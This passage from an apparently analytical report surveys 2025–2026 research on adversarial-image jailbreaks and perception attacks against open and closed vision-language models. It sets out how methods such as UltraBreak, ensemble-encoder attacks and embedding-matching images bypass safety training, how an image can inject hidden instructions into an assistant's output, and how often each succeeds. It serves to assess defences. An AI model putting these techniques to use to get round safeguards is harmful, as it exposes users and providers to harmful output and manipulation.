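*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, February 2026) presented UltraBreak, which transfers much better and needs only one surrogate model. The surrogate was Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

UltraBreak removes much of the freedom that Schaeffer and colleagues worried about. Throughout the optimization, it randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image, and it penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. This rules out patterns that depend on exact pixel values. The remaining patterns look somewhat like lettering, and Cui and colleagues suspect that they transfer because VLMs generally learn to read text in images.

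The other change is to the optimization target. The usual loss L rewards only one exact sequence of words, not equally harmful answers worded differently. UltraBreak represents both the model's output and the desired answer as vectors and rewards closeness in meaning. This helps because the limits on the image make the search harder, and an optimizer that targets exact words tends to get stuck. The attack also adds standard wording to each request to push the model towards compliance.

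Because of that wording, an unattacked model is not a sufficient baseline. We also need to know what the wording does on its own, which Cui and colleagues measured for all but one of the open models. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer, for two sets of requests:

| Target | AdvBench: no attack | Wording only | Wording and image | SafeBench: no attack | Wording only | Wording and image |
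|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (the surrogate) | 0 | 10 | 73 | 18 | 16 | 82 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2 | 10 | 72 | 23 | 51 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0 | 0 | 36 | 14 | 12 | 60 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21 | 91 | 93 | 80 | 92 | 88 |
| Kimi-VL | 4 | not given | 30 | 39 | not given | 68 |
| GLM-4.1V | 2 | 2 | 30 | 46 | 8 | 66 |

LLaVA-1.6 has the highest totals, but the image added almost nothing, since the wording alone did as well. The two other Qwen models come from the same developer as the surrogate, although Cui and colleagues point out that the models were trained separately. GLM-4.1V, from an unrelated family, is the clearest case of transfer. On AdvBench, the wording alone had no effect on it, and adding the image raised the rate from 2% to 30%. On a third set of requests, the average over the five models other than the surrogate rose from 35% to 59%.

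We can't calculate a protection value for GLM-4.1V without its white-box rate, which Cui and colleagues didn't measure. Protection would be about 0.60 if that rate were 73%, as on the surrogate, and about 0.72 if it were 100%. In either case, keeping the weights secret would still block most of the attack, but much less of it than in the experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues.

The scoring is open to question because Cui and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier, one of the two that Schaeffer and colleagues had rejected. They also scored the AdvBench answers with a second judge, StrongREJECT, which rates answers from 0 to 1 on how specific and convincing they are. The average score rose from 0.02 to 0.19 for GLM-4.1V and from 0.02 to 0.27 for Qwen2.5-VL. So the effect doesn't depend on one judge, though many of the answers were probably not very useful.

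Cui and colleagues also tested five commercial models, leaving out the most harmful requests in the first three tests:

| Closed model | No attack (%) | UltraBreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26 | 39 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 28 | 42 |
| Claude-3-haiku | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 20 |

The first three are small, cheap models. Their percentages are consistent with about 50 test requests per model, so UltraBreak produced roughly six extra harmful answers on GPT-4.1-nano, seven on Gemini and five on Claude. Any one of these gains could be luck, but all three together probably aren't. It is less clear that the image caused them, because Cui and colleagues don't report results for the added wording alone on these models. An earlier attack, UMK, which optimizes an image and text together, did almost as well on GPT-4.1-nano, at 38%, but on Gemini it did much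 worse than no attack.

UltraBreak had no visible benefit on the two larger models. Cui and colleagues attribute this to model size. In their tests on open models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and got worse with a larger target, and they lacked the resources to use a surrogate close to the size of a frontier model. Stronger safety training would produce the same result, and their data don't show which explanation is correct. Even with no attack, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered a quarter or more of the requests in ways the classifier labeled harmful, which suggests that many of these requests were mild or the classifier was too strict.

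### What a failed attack can rule out

Schaeffer and colleagues tested many models but essentially one method of attack, so their result doesn't show whether a different method would work. They write that "we do not claim that transfer attacks against VLMs do not exist". They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks and suggested that better constraints or a better optimizer might change the result.

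Cui and colleagues came close to testing that suggestion directly when they ran UltraBreak with parts removed. On AdvBench, the added wording alone succeeded 25% of the time on average across four target models. Adding an image optimized without the constraints raised the rate to 30%, nearly the same failure that Schaeffer and colleagues saw. With the constraints, the rate was 58%. The surrogate and targets were the same in both cases, so the method made the difference. The average includes LLaVA-1.6, where the success rate was already near its ceiling, and the gain on the other three models was larger.

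The negative result still stands. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the obvious attack gives an attacker almost no advantage against an unrelated model, which is a real obstacle for people who can only run existing tools. The result also held in later tests, where UMK succeeded on 70% of AdvBench requests on its surrogate but 5% across the other models, no better than with no attack.

The same caution applies to UltraBreak's failure on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It shows the limits of one image made with a 7-billion-parameter surrogate, but gives little evidence of how a larger surrogate or a later method would do against those models. Researchers are still working on both universality and transfer, most recently in *Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026). For about a year and a half between the first report from Schaeffer and colleagues and UltraBreak, an attacker would have had to invent a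 similar method, but Cui and colleagues have since published their code.

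## Experiments on related models: closed products built from open parts

Many closed products are related to open models. A company that wants an assistant for lawyers or programmers can download an open model, fine-tune it (train it further on its own data) and keep the resulting weights private. Outsiders can still download the original weights. Whether secrecy still protects the product depends on how much fine-tuning changes the model and which parts it changes.

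### How similar two models have to be

In the experiments on unrelated models, a shared encoder or language model gave the attacker no advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for transfer where it should be easiest, between models that differ in a single detail of their training. Their four Prismatic models shared an encoder (a version of CLIP), a language model (Vicuna) and the random starting values for the connector. One model was trained on a single dataset of instructions about images, and the other three on that dataset plus one or two more. An image optimized on the first model raised the average harm score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with a score of about 87.5% on the first model itself.

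The length of training also mattered. The team optimized an image on a model trained for one epoch, or one pass through the data, and tried it on later versions of the same model. It worked best on the versions at 1.25 and 1.5 epochs and less well at 2. At 3 epochs the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack. Schaeffer and colleagues saw jailbreak rates vary by as much as 10 points through random sampling alone, so the attack may have had no effect by then.

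Changing the order of training stopped attacks from transferring. A developer can train the connector and the language model together from the start (one-stage training), or train the connector alone first and then both together (two-stage training). The two methods produce equally good models, but an image that jailbroke a one-stage model had no effect on a two-stage model made from identical parts. In two-stage training, the connector has already changed when the language model starts adapting to it. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that how image information enters the language model is critical for transfer, which fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that each connector learns its own way of converting images.

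The researchers then set aside one of nine of these closely related models as the target and optimized images on one, two or all eight of the others at once. Transfer improved as the number of attacked models grew, and with eight the target's score came close to the maximum. The only exception was the two-stage model, on which even images optimized on all eight of the others failed. Since eight unrelated models had produced no transfer, adding models evidently helps only if they resemble the target.

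These results can be converted into protection values if we assume that a white-box attack would reach 87.5% on every target:

| How the target differs from the attacked model or models | Score without attack | Score under attack | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training data | about 15% | 40–60% | 0.38–0.66 |
| Three epochs instead of one | about 30% | about 40% | 0.83 |
| Two-stage instead of one-stage training | not given | no transfer | about 1 |
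| One small difference from each of eight attacked relatives | not given | near the maximum | near 0 |

A modest amount of extra training removed much of the attack's effect, which might reassure a company with a private fine-tuned model. But an attacker who has the public base can fine-tune it eight times to produce eight related models. It is also hard to predict how safe a particular product is, because Schaeffer and colleagues describe the models in their successful cases as "highly similar" but admit that they have no mathematical definition of the term.

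### Images that survive fine-tuning

An attacker may not need to train any related models. *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulated them by making small random changes to the weights of the public model's vision encoder throughout the optimization. The image then had to work on a range of slightly different models, which the researchers hoped would include privately fine-tuned ones. In this grey-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the private training and sends no queries to the target while making the image. The attack also adds an instruction to each request, telling the model how to begin its answer.

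The public bases were the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both on 3,927 examples designed to improve a model's reasoning about safety, each time retraining a different combination of parts. They then tested three attacks, all prepared on the public base: the added text alone, an ordinary optimized image, and the new image together with the text. The table gives the percentage of 520 AdvBench requests on which each attack succeeded, with no limit on pixel changes:

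| Parts retrained | 2B: text only | 2B: ordinary image | 2B: new attack | 7B: text only | 7B: ordinary image | 7B: new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the public base) | 90.4 | 94.8 | 99.7 | 15.0 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Language model | 7.9 | 52.2 | 98.9 | 2.3 | 43.1 | 93.1 |
| Language model and connector | 8.9 | 46.7 | 99.2 | 1.5 | 46.3 | 92.6 |
| Language model and encoder | 5.4 | 0 | 96.7 | 1.9 | 0 | 89.2 |
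| Everything | 5.8 | 0 | 96.4 | 1.9 | 0 | 86.5 |

Ordinary attack images never worked once the encoder had changed, even though training on fewer than 4,000 examples can't have changed it very much. This fits Lin and colleagues' observation that tiny changes to a model's weights can stop an image optimized on that model from working. When the developer left the encoder unchanged, ordinary attack images kept much of their effect, succeeding on about 24% to 71% of requests across all the perturbation budgets tested.

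Retraining the connector made little difference here, although Schaeffer and colleagues found that the connector was critical. This is probably because fine-tuning starts from a finished connector and changes it little, whereas one-stage and two-stage training produce connectors that were never similar. If so, a company that fine-tunes a complete public VLM gets less protection than one that trains its own connector from scratch to join a public encoder and language model.

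The new attack succeeded on 96.41% of requests for the fully retrained 2B model and 86.54% for the 7B model. If we assume that a white-box attack would always succeed on these models and use the text-only rate in place of S₀, protection is about 0.04 for the 2B model and 0.14 for the 7B model. Protection was complete against ordinary images. The private weights were the same in both cases, so a company that had tested its product only with ordinary images would have badly overestimated how much protection secrecy gave.

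The success rates are probably too high. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it opened with "Sure, here is" and contained no refusal keyword. The added text asks for that opening, so a model that obeyed the instruction and then wrote something useless could count as jailbroken. The test also used all of AdvBench, including 50 requests that had been used to optimize the images. Those make up at most a tenth of the test requests, so the scoring is the more serious problem.

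The image clearly had an effect, because the text alone rarely worked on the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues also ran the attack with parts removed, against 7B models that they had fully retrained on either the safety examples or a general dataset of 205,000 examples:

| Version of the attack | Safety fine-tuning | General fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Without simulated weight changes | 1.92% | 26.35% |
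| Without the added text | 17.69% | 52.50% |
| Complete attack | 86.54% | 91.15% |

On the safety-tuned model, the text succeeded on 1.92% of requests, both alone and with an image made without the simulated changes. The version without the text is the best guide to what the image can do by itself. Its success rate was 17.69%, far below the headline figure but well above the 0% for ordinary images.

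Another test used neither the added text nor the keyword scoring. Wang and colleagues gave the safety-tuned 7B model 1,225 sentence openings chosen to provoke toxic continuations. With the new image, the share of toxic continuations rose from 15% to 58% according to one classifier, and from 5% to 49% according to another. Ordinary images without a pixel limit lowered both figures. This is the study's most convincing evidence that an image attack can still work after full fine-tuning, although it concerns toxic text, not useful help with a crime.

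Fine-tuning can also make an attack less necessary. When Wang and colleagues retrained only the language component of the 7B model on the general dataset, the share of harmful requests it did not refuse rose from 0.38% to 45.38% without any attack. A model can fail to refuse a request without giving harmful help. Still, when a company fine-tunes an open model on harmless data, the fine-tuning may reduce the model's safety more than optimized images would.

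The attack has limits. It can set pixels to any value, so a person checking the image would probably notice the attack. Commercial fine-tuning can involve millions of examples, far more than these tests used. Wang and colleagues report that the images transferred poorly to GPT-4o and to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family. A new generation doesn't reliably prevent transfer, though. UltraBreak, which used the same 7B model as its surrogate, later succeeded on 36% of AdvBench requests on Qwen2.5-VL.

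### When only the encoder is public

Some products may share nothing with an open model except the vision encoder. *Jailbreak in pieces* describes an attack for this case, which needs neither the connector nor the language model. The attacker starts with a picture of something harmful, h, and optimizes an innocent-looking image x′ until the encoder φ gives both nearly the same vectors:

φ(x′) ≈ φ(h), and therefore P(φ(x′)) ≈ P(φ(h)).

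The second part holds for practically any connector P, because a connector that receives nearly the same vectors produces nearly the same output. The language model therefore receives nearly the same input as it would from the harmful picture, while a person sees a harmless one. The attacker pairs the image with a vague question about its contents, so the text looks harmless too. Making one image took 10 to 15 minutes on a single small cloud processor.

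The researchers tested the attack on two open models that use CLIP as their encoder, with 6,400 queries in eight categories, including violence and self-harm. Three volunteers judged the answers without seeing the inputs. Images that combined harmful objects with written words were the most effective, succeeding 87.0% of the time on LLaVA and 63.3% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. The researchers attribute the lower figure to LLaMA-Adapter V2's poorer understanding of images, not to better safety.

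Attacks that matched an image to the vectors CLIP gives a harmful phrase succeeded less than 1% of the time. CLIP places images and text in separate regions of its vector space, and an image pushed into the text region is probably unlike anything the rest of the model was trained on.

This success is consistent with the finding that a shared encoder alone doesn't make an image optimized through a whole model more effective. The image here only has to resemble another picture, so this is a perception attack used for a jailbreak.

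The disguised image can't achieve more than the harmful picture it imitates, so a model that refuses to discuss the picture when it is shown openly should also refuse the disguised version. The disguise mainly helps get the picture past human viewers and automatic filters. Schaeffer and colleagues list LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2 as models without any safety training after the encoder was attached. The 87.0% figure is therefore weak evidence about a commercial product whose developer has trained it to refuse harmful pictures.

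The method may be more dangerous when the user is the victim. The researchers made images whose vectors matched those of a picture containing written instructions. A user might receive such an image by email or find it on a website, then ask an assistant to write a message while the image is in view. In three test situations, including a cover letter and a note to a boss, the attacker's content appeared in 81% of LLaVA's answers and 42% of LLaMA-Adapter V2's. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might not help, because the hidden instruction can be ordinary.

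A developer can interfere with the attack by retraining the encoder, because the attacker's copy then produces different vectors from the product's. The results on Qwen2-VL suggest that this would stop images optimized on a single set of weights, but perhaps not images made to tolerate changes in the weights. Keeping the choice of encoder secret is a weaker measure. *ADVEDM* (2025) tested perception attacks using four public encoders together in place of the unknown ones in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. Success fell by only about 20% and 30% for its two attacks, compared with tests where the attacker knew the encoder.

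### Open models as stand-ins for their makers' closed ones

Some developers publish small models and sell access to larger ones. In *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) used four open models as surrogates for closed ones, training a program on each open model to generate jailbreak images and then trying the images on a matching closed model. Qwen2-VL-7B and GLM-4V-9B come from the same developers as their targets, Qwen-VL-Max and GLM-4V-Plus. The researchers paired Gemma 3 with Gemini 1.5 Pro because Google describes the two families as products of the same research and technology, and MiniGPT-4 with GPT-4o because earlier studies had done so on the grounds that the two behave similarly.

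The study's main subject is an attacker who sends the same harmful request to several models and needs only one of them to comply. Xiang and colleagues therefore also trained the four image generators jointly, so that each could specialize in the requests on which its own model was weakest. These are the success rates on AdvBench:

| Open surrogate | Closed target | Generators trained separately | Generators trained jointly |
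|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen-VL-Max | 43.6% | 51.2% |
| GLM-4V-9B | GLM-4V-Plus | 52.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.9% | 46.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | GPT-4o | 47.7% | 55.2% |
| All four | At least one of the four | 69.5% | 86.8% |

These appear to be by far the best results for image jailbreaks on closed models in the experiments so far, but they are much less convincing as evidence that a shared developer matters. MiniGPT-4 has no known connection to GPT-4o, yet that pair did better than the two Qwen models. Xiang and colleagues report that random pairings performed worse than the chosen ones, which would support a benefit from using related models, but they give no figures for the random pairings.

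They also don't report how often the closed models gave harmful answers without an attack, so we can't tell how much the images added. One comparison suggests that much of the effect came from something other than shared weaknesses. The separately trained generator for Qwen2-VL-7B succeeded on 38.5% of requests against that model, but on 43.6% against Qwen-VL-Max. We wouldn't normally expect an image to work better on a model it wasn't made for. Perhaps Qwen-VL-Max was less well guarded. The content of the images could also be responsible, because the method starts from a picture related to the harmful request, and its subject carries over to any model that can recognize it.

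The bottom row of the table matters more to society than to any one provider, because someone who wants harmful help doesn't care which product supplies it. If secrecy perfectly protects three companies' models but a fourth company sells a poorly protected product built from an open model, the attacker will use that product.

### Which products have open parts

Several companies built commercial products on open weights in 2026. In *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, an overview for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Wu (2026) names four that used Kimi, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor, a US coding tool, built its Composer 2 model by training Kimi K2.5 further, mostly on code, and then applying large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. It used the same base for Composer 2.5 in May. The startups Cognition and Cosine also built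 their main software-engineering products on Kimi models.

The fourth company, Harvey, is a legal AI firm in San Francisco that built its first in-house model, Tenet, on the newer Kimi K3 (Chen, 2026, *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*). According to Wu, the specialized training took roughly two months and used about 1,750 simulated legal work environments. Moonshot released K3's weights on July 27, so anyone can now download the model that Tenet started from (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*).

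These cases show a shared base, but not that an image attack would carry over. Wu describes training for coding and legal work and doesn't mention whether the finished products accept images or whether anyone retrained a vision encoder. A company that cares mainly about code or contracts has little reason to retrain the encoder, and leaving it unchanged is riskier than retraining it. But months of commercial training could move the rest of the model much further from its base than the datasets in the Qwen2-VL experiments did.

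Outsiders can't tell whether leading closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini use an encoder that anyone can download or one that started from public weights. Google says Gemma and Gemini come from the same research and technology, which could mean that they share methods, data or weights. Only shared weights would put Gemini in the same position as the fine-tuned Qwen models.

Open and closed models may also be related through their training data. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that American firms accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models through distillation. If the accusation is right, some open models were trained on the answers of closed ones and may resemble them more than their separate origins suggest. Distillation has increased the transfer of jailbreaks between open models, but it is less clear that it would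 do the same for optimized images, because training on another model's written answers doesn't copy its encoder or connector.

### Where secrecy protects least

A product has the least protection if its developer fine-tuned a public VLM and left the vision encoder unchanged. Ordinary attack images still worked on such models in up to 71% of cases, and an attacker can compute the encoder's vectors exactly. Retraining the encoder improves protection against existing tools, but it probably won't stop an attacker who prepares for it. A product that combines a public encoder with a privately trained connector and language model should resist most jailbreaks optimized through a whole model, but it remains exposed to attacks on the encoder alone. The evidence is too weak to say whether a closed model is more vulnerable when it shares only a developer with an open one.

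Hiding the name of the base model helps only a little. Few open VLMs are popular, so an attacker who doesn't know which one a product uses can make an image for each and try them all. Employees, technical reports and press coverage may also reveal the name, as they did for Composer and Tenet.

A company that fine-tunes an open model has an advantage over outside researchers because it has both the public base and its own private weights. It can run the grey-box and white-box attacks on the same product and calculate directly how much protection withholding the weights provides. The experiments on Qwen2-VL ran on a single processor, except for the fine-tuning, which took four. Any company that can fine-tune a VLM therefore has enough computing power to measure this protection, but the test images must be designed to survive the fine-tuning.

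## Tests on deployed closed systems

Anyone with an account can upload an altered image to a closed model and read the answer. Several teams did this in 2026 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their perception attacks usually worked, but image jailbreaks on recent models worked less than half the time, and the best of these jailbreaks also used the target's earlier answers.

### How public encoders stand in for a secret one

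A perception attack of this kind starts with two pictures: a photograph x that the attacker alters, and a picture t that the attacker wants the model to describe instead. The attacker looks for an altered version x′ that several public encoders f₁, …, f_M represent almost as they represent t:

minimize Σₘ D( fₘ(x′), fₘ(t) ), with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i.

D measures the distance between vectors.

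Using several encoders helps because their gradients partly agree. Suppose each gradient has a part common to all encoders and a part specific to its own. When the attacker adds up M gradients, the common part grows M-fold, while the specific parts grow only by about √M because they point in unrelated directions. With five encoders, the common part therefore grows about 2.2 times as much as the rest. Real gradients don't divide this neatly, but the sum still favours image changes that affect encoders in general, and a secret encoder will probably respond to those too. Once the secret encoder represents the altered photograph as t, the product describes t.

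Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested their attack, FRA-Attack, with one version of the CLIP encoder and with three. Using three raised the success rate from 23% to 76.8% on Claude Opus 4.6, from 6% to 44.5% on GPT-5.4, and from 14% to 50.8% on Gemini 3 Flash.

Adding encoders trained in different ways helps further. The older M-Attack normally uses three versions of CLIP. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, added DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and the encoder from the small open model InternVL3-1B. M-Attack's success rate rose by 7 to 12 percentage points on five open models and by 23 points on a sixth, InternVL3-78B, a larger model from the same family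 as InternVL3-1B. An encoder from a model related to the target evidently helps with perception attacks as well as with jailbreaks.

### How often closed models described the wrong picture

Jia and colleagues used five such encoders for their attack, IAU-FOA, which appeared in October 2026. They paired 1,000 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels with 1,000 chosen pictures. Each closed model received the instruction "Describe this image, no longer than 25 words", once with the altered photograph and once with the chosen picture, and GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions. The table compares IAU-FOA with MPCAttack, the strongest earlier attack on average, at the same limit of 16/255:

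| Closed model | MPCAttack (%) | IAU-FOA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9 | 59.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.1 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3 | 81.2 |

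IAU-FOA averaged 66.7% on the five newest models (the three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash) and 75.0% on the six older ones. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how the attack would do on other models, because Jia and colleagues chose its settings by trying them on the six older models and apparently not on the newest ones. Those trials used 100 pairs of pictures, and the average reached 85.5%.

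Newer models weren't reliably harder to fool. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 resisted attacks somewhat better than their predecessors, but Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted them slightly less well than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Better attacks also outweighed OpenAI's improvement, since IAU-FOA fooled every version of GPT-5.6 more often than MPCAttack had fooled GPT-5.5.

Unlike a jailbreak, this kind of success almost never happens by chance. Two weak attacks in the same comparison scored under 1% on all six older closed models, so the judge rarely mistakes a description of one picture for that of another. We can therefore set S₀ to zero. If an attacker with the weights would always succeed, the protection from withholding them averaged about 0.33 across the five newest models, from 0.19 for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 0.44 for GPT-5.6 Luna.

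The measurements replicate well. Three teams, two of which share a member, tested M-Attack on GPT-5.4 and measured success rates of 21.9%, 23.4% and 23.0%, although their set-ups differed slightly. On the same model, FRA-Attack reached 44.5%, Wang and colleagues' main attack, PRAF-Attack, reached 60.8%, and IAU-FOA reached 67.2%. The highest known success rate on this closed model thus nearly tripled as attacks improved, without any leak of its weights.

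Yuan and colleagues found that having a model reason before it answers gave practically no protection against FRA-Attack. With reasoning switched on, the attack succeeded 46.1% of the time on GPT-5.4, 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash, all within three percentage points of the rates without reasoning. They suggest that the damage happens when the model takes in the image, so any later reasoning starts from false evidence.

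Researchers can attack open models as if their weights were secret, which makes these models a useful comparison. Jia and colleagues did this with six open models and succeeded 86.3% of the time, although two of the six were from the same family as InternVL3-1B. The same kind of attack succeeded only about 11 to 20 percentage points less often on the closed models. Stronger training may explain some of that difference, but the open models may also resemble the public encoders more.

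The most resistant model in the FRA-Attack tests was an open one, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. It described the chosen picture only 28.0% of the time, less often than any closed model. Secrecy can't explain this low rate, because anyone can download Gemma's encoder and attack it directly. The rate is probably low because the encoder responds differently from the three versions of CLIP, and a closed model could get a low score for the same reason.

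### What counts as a success

All these rates depend on a similarity threshold of 0.5. The judge's instructions reserve scores from 0.5 to 0.7 for descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. A score above 0.8 requires closely related descriptions of the same subject. Wang and colleagues recalculated PRAF-Attack's success rate at stricter thresholds:

| Closed model | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
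|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 54.3% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 40.8% | 31.8% | 17.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3% | 58.1% | 49.0% | 29.9% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2% | 50.5% | 41.3% | 25.5% | 7.9% |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2% | 51.4% | 41.9% | 25.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5% | 60.0% | 49.6% | 30.7% | 9.5% |

On GPT-5.4, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the rate almost in half. The results at the strictest threshold, 0.9, are harder to interpret, because even two descriptions of the chosen picture by the same model might not always score 0.9 against each other.

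The threshold that matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker trying to get a banned picture past a content filter may only need the filter to misidentify the main subject. If so, 0.5 is a fair test. Making a shopping agent misread a price requires changing how it reads an exact detail, and none of these thresholds tests for that.

Yuan and colleagues added a check that depends less on a judge's opinion. They had GPT-4o pick up to three nouns from the description of the chosen picture, then looked for those nouns or close synonyms in the description of the altered photograph. With FRA-Attack, at least one noun appeared in 73% of GPT-5.4's descriptions and 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's, but all of them appeared in only 20% and 28%.

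The instructions to the models may also have raised the measured success rates. They limited answers to 25 words for IAU-FOA and 20 for PRAF-Attack, which leaves a model little room to mention traces of the original photograph or odd-looking noise. Yuan and colleagues set no limit and reported lower rates, but they also used fewer encoders, so we can't tell how much the limit mattered. They also note that they tested only descriptions, not specific questions or longer conversations, and that they didn't design their attack for screenshots full of text. Wang and colleagues had trouble when the target picture contained dense text and the original photograph had strong patterns. Rates of 60% or 70% may therefore not apply to agents that read web pages.

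### The room an attack needs

The limit of 16/255 matters a great deal. Yuan and colleagues varied it for FRA-Attack and averaged the results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash:

| Perturbation budget | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% |
| 8/255 | 28.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% |

Changes of 16/255 can be visible, although researchers often describe them as imperceptible. PRAF-Attack's altered photographs averaged 0.73 against the originals on a standard scale of structural similarity, where 1 means two images are identical. A person who glances at such a photograph still recognizes what it shows, but may notice the noise when looking closely at a plain area. The attack hardly worked at 4/255, where the change would be much harder to see. White-box and grey-box attackers do better with small changes. *PA-Attack* needed only 2/255 when it had the target's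 encoder. One effect of secrecy, then, is to force attackers to make larger and more visible changes.

Withholding model weights doesn't force attackers to spend much money. Yuan and colleagues made 1,000 attack images in three hours on four high-end processors, or about 43 seconds of processor time per image. PRAF-Attack took about 109 seconds per image on an older type of processor.

An attacker may not need a separate computation for each photograph. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) presents a method that computes one pattern of changes for each chosen picture. The attacker can add this pattern to any photograph, again within 16/255, to make a model see the chosen picture in it. On photographs not used to compute the pattern, the method beat the best earlier universal attack by 23.7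 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0.

Making one pattern that works on many photographs is harder than altering a single photograph, because the pattern can't exploit the details of any particular image. But some attackers would find it more useful, since they could prepare it before choosing a photograph, add it instantly, and give it to people who couldn't compute one themselves.

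### Image jailbreaks on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Image jailbreaks have a weaker record on closed models. UltraBreak's image, for example, had no visible benefit on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Jailbreak Connectivity* reports much more success with images built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and tested on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro between September 16 and October 20, 2026. On average, these images succeeded 41.94% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.05% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FigStep, an attack that draws the harmful request as text in an image, reached 17.25% and 19.71%.

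The name comes from the researchers' conclusion that successful images form connected regions, which an attacker can search for images that also work on other models. The researchers made two different images that jailbroke the same open model, then tested images between them. Along a straight line from one to the other, 12 of 21 images worked, and the failures clustered in the middle. They also found a curved path between the two along which all 21 images worked.

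To steer that search towards a closed model, the researchers trained two small classifiers for each target, both built on CLIP. One predicts from an image whether the target will answer or refuse, and the other predicts whether an answer would be harmful. The training labels record how the target itself responded, so the method falls between a pure transfer attack and a query attack. An attacker has to send jailbreak images to the product and collect its answers before making the final images, which gives the provider a chance to notice.

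Using the target's answers made the attack much more successful in tests on two other open models. With both classifiers, images built on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 70.0% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 78.6% on Gemma 3 12B. Without the classifier that predicts refusals, the rates fell to 39.3% and 55.6%. Success rates on closed models would probably fall by a similar amount if an attacker couldn't collect their answers.

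### Mild and serious requests

The requests came from two standard sets, which the researchers sorted into the 13 categories of a benchmark called MM-SafetyBench. These follow OpenAI's usage policies and include requests for financial advice and legal opinions, which many people wouldn't consider dangerous. GPT-6 judged whether each answer was harmful. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs:

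| Category | GPT-5.6: FigStep | GPT-5.6: new attack | Gemini 3.1 Pro: FigStep | Gemini 3.1 Pro: new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 27.7 | 59.8 | 32.0 | 65.6 |
| Legal opinion | 25.5 | 56.1 | 15.4 | 41.7 |
| Health consultation | 7.1 | 24.9 | 11.7 | 36.2 |
| Political lobbying | 3.5 | 18.9 | 30.0 | 62.8 |
| Government decisions | 18.6 | 44.3 | 32.7 | 56.7 |
| Economic harm | 12.7 | 34.5 | 33.3 | 67.5 |
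| Sexual content | 24.6 | 54.6 | 14.5 | 39.8 |
| Privacy violation | 28.2 | 60.7 | 16.4 | 43.0 |
| Fraud | 22.0 | 50.2 | 23.3 | 53.1 |
| Physical harm | 21.4 | 49.2 | 13.9 | 39.4 |
| Malware | 18.6 | 44.5 | 17.3 | 44.3 |
| Hate speech | 9.7 | 27.1 | 8.6 | 31.7 |
| Illegal activity | 4.5 | 20.6 | 7.3 | 29.9 |

Some of the highest rates are in mild categories, but those categories don't explain the overall result. In the last six rows, which cover the more serious requests, the new attack averages 42.0% on GPT-5.6, the same as its overall average on that model, and 40.2% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, seven points below its overall average there. However, the categories are broad, and a request under "physical harm" can still be fairly harmless.

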